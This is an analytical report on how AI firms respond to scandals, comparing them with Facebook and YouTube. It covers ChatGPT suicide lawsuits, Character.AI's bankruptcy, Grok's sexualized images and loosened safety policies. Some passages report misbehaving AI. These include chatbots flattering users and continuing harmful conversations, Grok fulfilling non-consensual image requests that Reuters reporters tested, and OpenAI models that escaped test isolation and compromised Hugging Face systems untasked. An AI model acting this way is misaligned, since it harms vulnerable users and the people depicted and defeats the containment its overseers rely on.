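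OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its answer, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still carry on a harmful conversation.

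On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It soon acknowledged that its protections could weaken in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents when a child seems to be planning self-harm. In January 2026 it began predicting users' ages from how they use their accounts, so it could apply stricter settings to probable minors regardless of the age they had given. It also began searching conversations for signs of suicide risk. Its investigators had previously looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for users in distress.

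The lawsuit probably hastened the parental controls, which arrived about a month later, although the FTC also began questioning chatbot companies that September. But OpenAI made the most important improvement almost three weeks before the Raines sued, when it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI says it has since improved detection of these.

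The scale of the harm is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to the hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

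Like Facebook's staff, OpenAI's had seen some of the danger early. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested an earlier model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### Return visits and friendlier chatbots

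In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could soon choose its personality.

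OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable for people who use it to write code or plan a trip, but lonely people who become dependent on it also return more often. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Even so, the results gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with a usage target.

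Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from users who wanted the riskier model. Public anger had helped remove a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, people who had become attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI brought it back even though it was still sycophantic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* pointed out that even users without delusions can form such attachments. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

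Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued the company over her death. Her son had killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) called it the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The suit alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to release GPT-4o sooner. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a related case.

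On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say many of the claims resemble those Meta had just settled. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive.

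### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's users could talk for hours to characters that acted as friends, therapists or lovers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after what *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes as a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and two Texas families sued in December. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother said that her son developed paranoia, had daily panic attacks and cut his arm in front of his family after months of using the app.

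Character.AI first responded with modest changes, including links to a crisis line, a reminder after an hour of use and a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the app's main feature, by 25 November and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. This was a more drastic design change than any Meta made voluntarily, since Facebook never removed its feed from teenagers.

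According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions. The FTC was investigating it and six other companies, and the day before the announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The effects of publicity and litigation are hard to separate here, because the news coverage was about the lawsuits. But a year of bad press had produced only the smaller changes, and the ban came when lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a proposed law coincided.

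The ban also didn't change the company's incentive to keep adults talking. In the bankruptcy case, state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. If those numbers are right, the ban affected about a tenth of the company's American accounts, though some teenagers had presumably given a false age.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and hired its founders. In a joint statement quoted by AEI, Character.AI and the families' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. This praise is weak evidence because it came from parties who had just settled. The same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to children, according to Bloomberg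 Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its court filings listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

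Lawsuits and scandal clearly hurt Character.AI, but they can't fully explain its collapse. Its founders had left for Google two months before Garcia sued, and running chatbots for millions of people who mostly pay nothing is expensive. Google settled the same cases and could easily afford to. The difference suggests that Character.AI couldn't survive the scandal because its finances were weak, so its collapse is weak evidence of what a similar scandal would do to OpenAI or another company with far more money.

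Character.AI's bankruptcy created a new risk for users, because the company could now sell its records of their intimate conversations to pay its debts. A company about to disappear also has little reputation left to protect. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on any transfer of user data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract included none of them. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Character.AI also tried to keep the main bidder's identity secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the auction. The bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which belonged to the investment firm Octave Advisors.

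Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had earlier demanded that the app remove Disney's characters, bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would continue and that minors' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. The states' objections are the most likely reason for that exclusion. The buyer would still get adults' conversations. A court was to decide whether to approve the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

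### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were not really customers of xAI, and they had not agreed to have their photographs edited or the results posted.

The research group AI Forensics examined images that Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Software estimated ages, so the figures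 for children are rough.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the platform. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make abusive ones. About five days later, X said Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where that was illegal. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* asked why X had not built in such limits from the start.

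After these changes, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualized versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The reporters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer posting such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, so the technology to prevent the images existed. The tests were too small to give a precise failure rate, but they show that X had restricted Grok's public posts much more than the images it would make in private.

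Governments had more influence on X than they had on OpenAI in April 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, until X promised safeguards. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, before the second set of restrictions (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission also opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*), and Britain's data protection regulator began its own inquiry.

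These investigations moved much more slowly than X did. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, even Ofcom's provisional decision was still months away in early 2026. Ofcom also found that Britain's Online Safety Act covered what users shared on X but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. The British government said in February that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. As with California's privacy law after Cambridge Analytica, the scandal gave legislators a reason to close a gap in the law for the whole industry.

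xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and the scandal did not end that strategy. Musk had already shown at Twitter that he would accept a large loss of advertising, so there was little reason to expect bad publicity alone to change the strategy.

### What usually follows an AI incident

These three cases are among the most famous, and companies may respond differently to cases that get less attention. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted to a public database of AI controversies before December 2024. They identified ten kinds of response by reading 200 cases closely, then used a language model to search the summaries and linked articles for each kind. The model's labels matched the human coders' labels 87% of the time.

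| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
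| End of the product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

AI companies made a statement in 489 cases and changed a design in 109. The study probably undercounts repairs, because a company may fix a fault quietly, and reporters may have stopped covering the incident by then. In some incidents, users also misused a sound product, which a redesign might not have prevented. Even so, design changes followed only about one incident in ten, so the famous cases of OpenAI, Character.AI and X, which all made such changes, are a poor guide to how companies respond to ordinary incidents.

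*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a different database of 962 incidents. The database's editors had tagged responses to 48 of them, but only five of the tagged reports were official, voluntary statements from a company that had made or used the AI. The rest were mostly replies to journalists or other people's reactions. The paper found tentative signs that organizations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organization. This pattern fits the British evidence that reputation protects business partners better than outsiders, but rests on very few cases.

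Denial is common enough that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gave it a separate category in *When AI Fails, What Works?*. They extracted responses from 6,893 news articles about AI incidents and tried to sort them using a list of safety measures from published frameworks. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for types of response missing from that list, including product restrictions, court action, compensation and denial. The paper does not measure which responses reduced harm.

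Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also warn investors about important risks, so researchers can check whether their filings treat harm to outsiders as a risk to the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings from before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to reflect what had happened.

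A company can reduce a risk without mentioning it to investors, so the filings don't show how many problems went unfixed. But the gap between the two kinds of harm persisted when the researchers compared incidents within the same company. Their sample excludes unlisted companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

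## What the social media record predicts for AI firms

The record of Facebook and YouTube supports five predictions about AI firms whose safety work depends on their reputation. The table gives the basis for each prediction and the kind of evidence that would count against it.

| Prediction | Basis on social media | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms quickly fix outputs that embarrass them | YouTube gave advertisers new controls within weeks | Firms leave notorious failures in place for months when a fix is cheap |
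| They change the objectives that drive use and revenue late, and mostly under legal duty | Facebook kept ranking by predicted engagement, and Meta limited teenagers' time only in a settlement | A firm gives up substantial use or revenue after publicity alone |
| Leaks lead them to restrict internal research | Employees say Meta changed its research rules about six weeks after Haugen's leak | A firm keeps studying harm after a damaging leak and publishes more |
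| Voluntary commitments weaken when pressure shifts | Meta ended American fact-checking and loosened its hate speech rules in 2025 | Firms keep expensive promises through a change in politics or competition |
| Joint restraint meets antitrust law | The advertisers' alliance closed within days of X's lawsuit | Courts quickly reject such suits, or a government authorizes cooperation |

### Quick fixes, and a break-in at Hugging Face

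The chatbot scandals mostly fit the prediction about quick fixes. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, and X restricted Grok's public images within about three weeks. Less famous failures may last longer, since researchers found few design changes after AI incidents in general.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target it. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its main policy on catastrophic risk and adding stronger monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was holding back its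 largest planned run of that kind.

Delaying a major training run costs far more than withdrawing an update, so OpenAI did more here than the social media record suggests it would. But publicity may not have been the main reason. OpenAI said its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and it had begun pausing some work after finding that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the policy's critical threshold for hacking ability. The victim was also another technology company, which could demand an explanation much more easily than scattered users could have.

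### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. In less than 200 days the business reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

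*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes ad software that uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction and shows a sponsored placement. This creates a somewhat different incentive from a social media feed, which earns more the longer people scroll. A chatbot probably earns most from conversations in which someone is deciding what to buy, and may earn little from a lonely user's three-hour chat. But people who use it every day will have more of these buying conversations, so the company still has reason to encourage daily use.

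That incentive is weak for now. OpenAI's $1 billion is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, while Meta's 2025 advertising revenue was about $55 per daily user of its apps. The gap also shows how much OpenAI could gain by becoming more like Meta.

OpenAI is also developing ways to assess "brand suitability", according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). If it follows YouTube's example, it will learn to keep advertisements out of conversations about suicide, which would protect advertisers but not users, long before it changes whatever keeps people talking.

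So far, the evidence on objectives supports the prediction. OpenAI set a target for more daily users after months of bad publicity, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors only under legal pressure. OpenAI's promise to reward long-term satisfaction is evidence against the prediction, because no law required it, but outsiders cannot see how much weight the company gives to long-term satisfaction.

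### Publishing bad news, and who may see it

Unlike Facebook, which refused to give senators its research on teenagers, AI firms have published some findings that a cautious lawyer might have wanted to keep private. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and estimated how many of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, later announced evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

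These disclosures don't test what a firm does after a leak, because the companies chose the timing and wording. A company that reports that its model can break into computers also shows customers that the model is very capable, whereas Instagram gained nothing by publishing research on girls' body image.

Anthropic has narrowed access to its regular reports on the risks of its models. Since July 2026, its policy has guaranteed the complete versions to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. The rest receive lightly edited copies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. Those are plausible concerns for a company trying to prevent theft, but the change also reduces the number of people who could expose a problem. The same policy lets staff report violations anonymously and commits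 the company not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

The law now protects some of these employees too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers. The Act does not cover giving documents to a newspaper, which is how Haugen's first became public.

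### Rewritten safety policies

AI firms' main voluntary commitments are their published policies on catastrophic risk. Each policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have ready when a model acquires those abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened important parts of their policies.

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that it had previously said it would release no model above "medium risk". According to The Decoder, the new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

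OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Some experts praised the clearer categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also called the structure more sensible, but said the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it says little about how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

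Anthropic made the larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a list of what it would do regardless of its rivals and a more demanding list of what the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

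- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
- The federal government had moved slowly, and politicians were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organization RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

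Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

The current policy promises delay only in certain competitive situations, which the table summarizes. The first two rows apply to models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
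| All its leading rivals can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table lists no commitment for a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company is giving up on hard commitments, but credits it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them.

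The social media record suggests that AI firms would face pressure from politics and competition. Unlike Meta in 2025, however, Anthropic combined its retreat with new commitments. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to submit some of these reports to outside reviewers. Firms have also moved in different directions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped it.

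Anthropic says the early policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union that require companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because of these laws, the practice of publishing frameworks should be more durable than Facebook's voluntary reforms. But each company writes its own framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. It can withdraw those extra commitments most easily.

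### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

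The arrangement closely resembles Facebook's 2019 privacy order but has no comparable penalties. The text allows that its steps might one day become law.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The best evidence against the prediction that commitments will weaken came from Anthropic on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision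 as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

No law required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors had reacted very differently in July 2018, when Facebook forecast slower growth and higher costs, including spending on safety.

One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors will tolerate, and six weeks is a short delay. Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory, which would be a harder test. Reputation may also have contributed to the decision to delay. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. If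 this criticism influenced the decision, then reputation produced an expensive safety measure before any disaster.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could keep pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four men's companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require, subscribers get less for their money. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

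The claim may be hard to prove. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the suit accuses the companies of agreeing in public, but a supportive post is not obviously an agreement about what each company will do. Still, the expense and risk of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation whatever a judge decides, as X's suit against advertisers showed.

Like those advertisers, an AI firm can lawfully act alone but may achieve little, and may also lose ground to competitors. Anthropic warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In July, senior employees of several leading firms signed a statement describing intense pressure not to slow down alone.

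Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Despite the lawsuit, OpenAI called in October for collective action combined with government intervention. But the most substantial step since then was Anthropic's delay, a decision by one company, and the plaintiffs accept decisions of that kind.

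### Where the precedent may mislead

An AI firm may be easier to hold responsible than a social media company. Section 230 may not protect it from liability for answers its chatbot composes, although the question is harder when an answer repeats a web page or a user's own words. Lawsuits have also come sooner. Instagram was 13 years old when 33 states jointly sued Meta over harm to young people, whereas the Raines sued OpenAI less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. If AI firms behave better than Facebook did, the reason may be fear of liability more than concern about bad publicity.

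AI firms also depend less on advertising than social media companies do. OpenAI sells subscriptions, services for businesses, and access to its models for other companies' software. Business customers have contracts and technical staff, and the British evidence on share prices suggests that reputation protects customers better than outsiders. Pressure from customers should therefore help with errors and data leaks, but it will help less with a model that gives a stranger advice on building a weapon, because the customer's own service may work perfectly. Customers can even oppose caution, as when some subscribers sued over a slowdown and others protested OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o.

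Some AI firms sell themselves partly on safety, which Facebook never did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

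This mechanism is credible because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023. But Amodei has a strong interest in his account being true, and later revisions to these policies showed that firms can also use a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax their own. A reputation for safety also gives a company more reason to conceal a scandal, because it has more to lose from one.

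### Harms that come before the scandal

The most important difference is that some of the harms AI firms describe might leave no opportunity to learn from them, which makes the social media precedent look too hopeful. Facebook could hire Burmese reviewers after the massacres because the company, its critics and its regulators were still there to learn from what had happened. Anthropic's policy covers biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, as well as sabotage by AI systems that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also uses irreversibility as one of five tests for deciding which dangerous abilities to track.

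There is a further problem even if a company foresees the danger perfectly. It cannot lose more than everything it has. Suppose a safeguard costing *C* would prevent a disaster that otherwise has probability *q*. Let *H* be the harm to everyone and *V* the company's total value. The safeguard is worth buying for society when

q × H > C

but for a company that cares only about its own losses when

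q × V > C

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than its own value. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 billion for a safeguard worth $10 billion to society. The people who run AI firms also have personal reasons to fear a catastrophe, since they and their families would suffer too, but concern for reputation alone would still lead firms to spend too little on protection.

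Smaller incidents could provide some of the missing warning. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model could escape its test environment without causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI was already tightening its rules by August. Such warnings work only if companies disclose their minor failures and those failures resemble the major ones.

### Arguments over the comparison

American politicians and campaigners were comparing AI with social media within months of ChatGPT's release. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had failed to act in time on social media. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), who worked for groups seeking to reform social media, reported that senators shared a determination not to repeat the mistake.

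Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made the best-known version of the argument in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024). They identified five attributes of social media that had harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They considered none of these evil in itself and proposed limits on how companies use the technology. They were right about advertising, which arrived in ChatGPT almost two years later. Virality fits less well because most conversations with a chatbot are private, though Grok's public images spread much like other posts on X.

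Sanders and Schneier (2025) return to the comparison in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*. They say that choices by executives, politicians and citizens may decide whether AI serves democratic or destructive ends (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's summary). They use social media to warn of what could happen, without claiming that it must. Amodei similarly rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, but he is more confident that companies will influence one another for the better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

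The Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, says AI firms are repeating social media companies' practice of releasing products quickly and treating safety as a public relations matter. It would rather regulate AI like medicines, whose makers cannot certify their own products as safe, and wants independent testing before AI systems reach the public.

American drug regulation owes much to scandal. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The rule applied to future drugs from every manufacturer, so protection no longer depended on a new scandal each time. Applying such a rule to AI would be difficult, however, because more powerful models can appear before testing ends, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. Anthropic found that its laboratory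 research on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.
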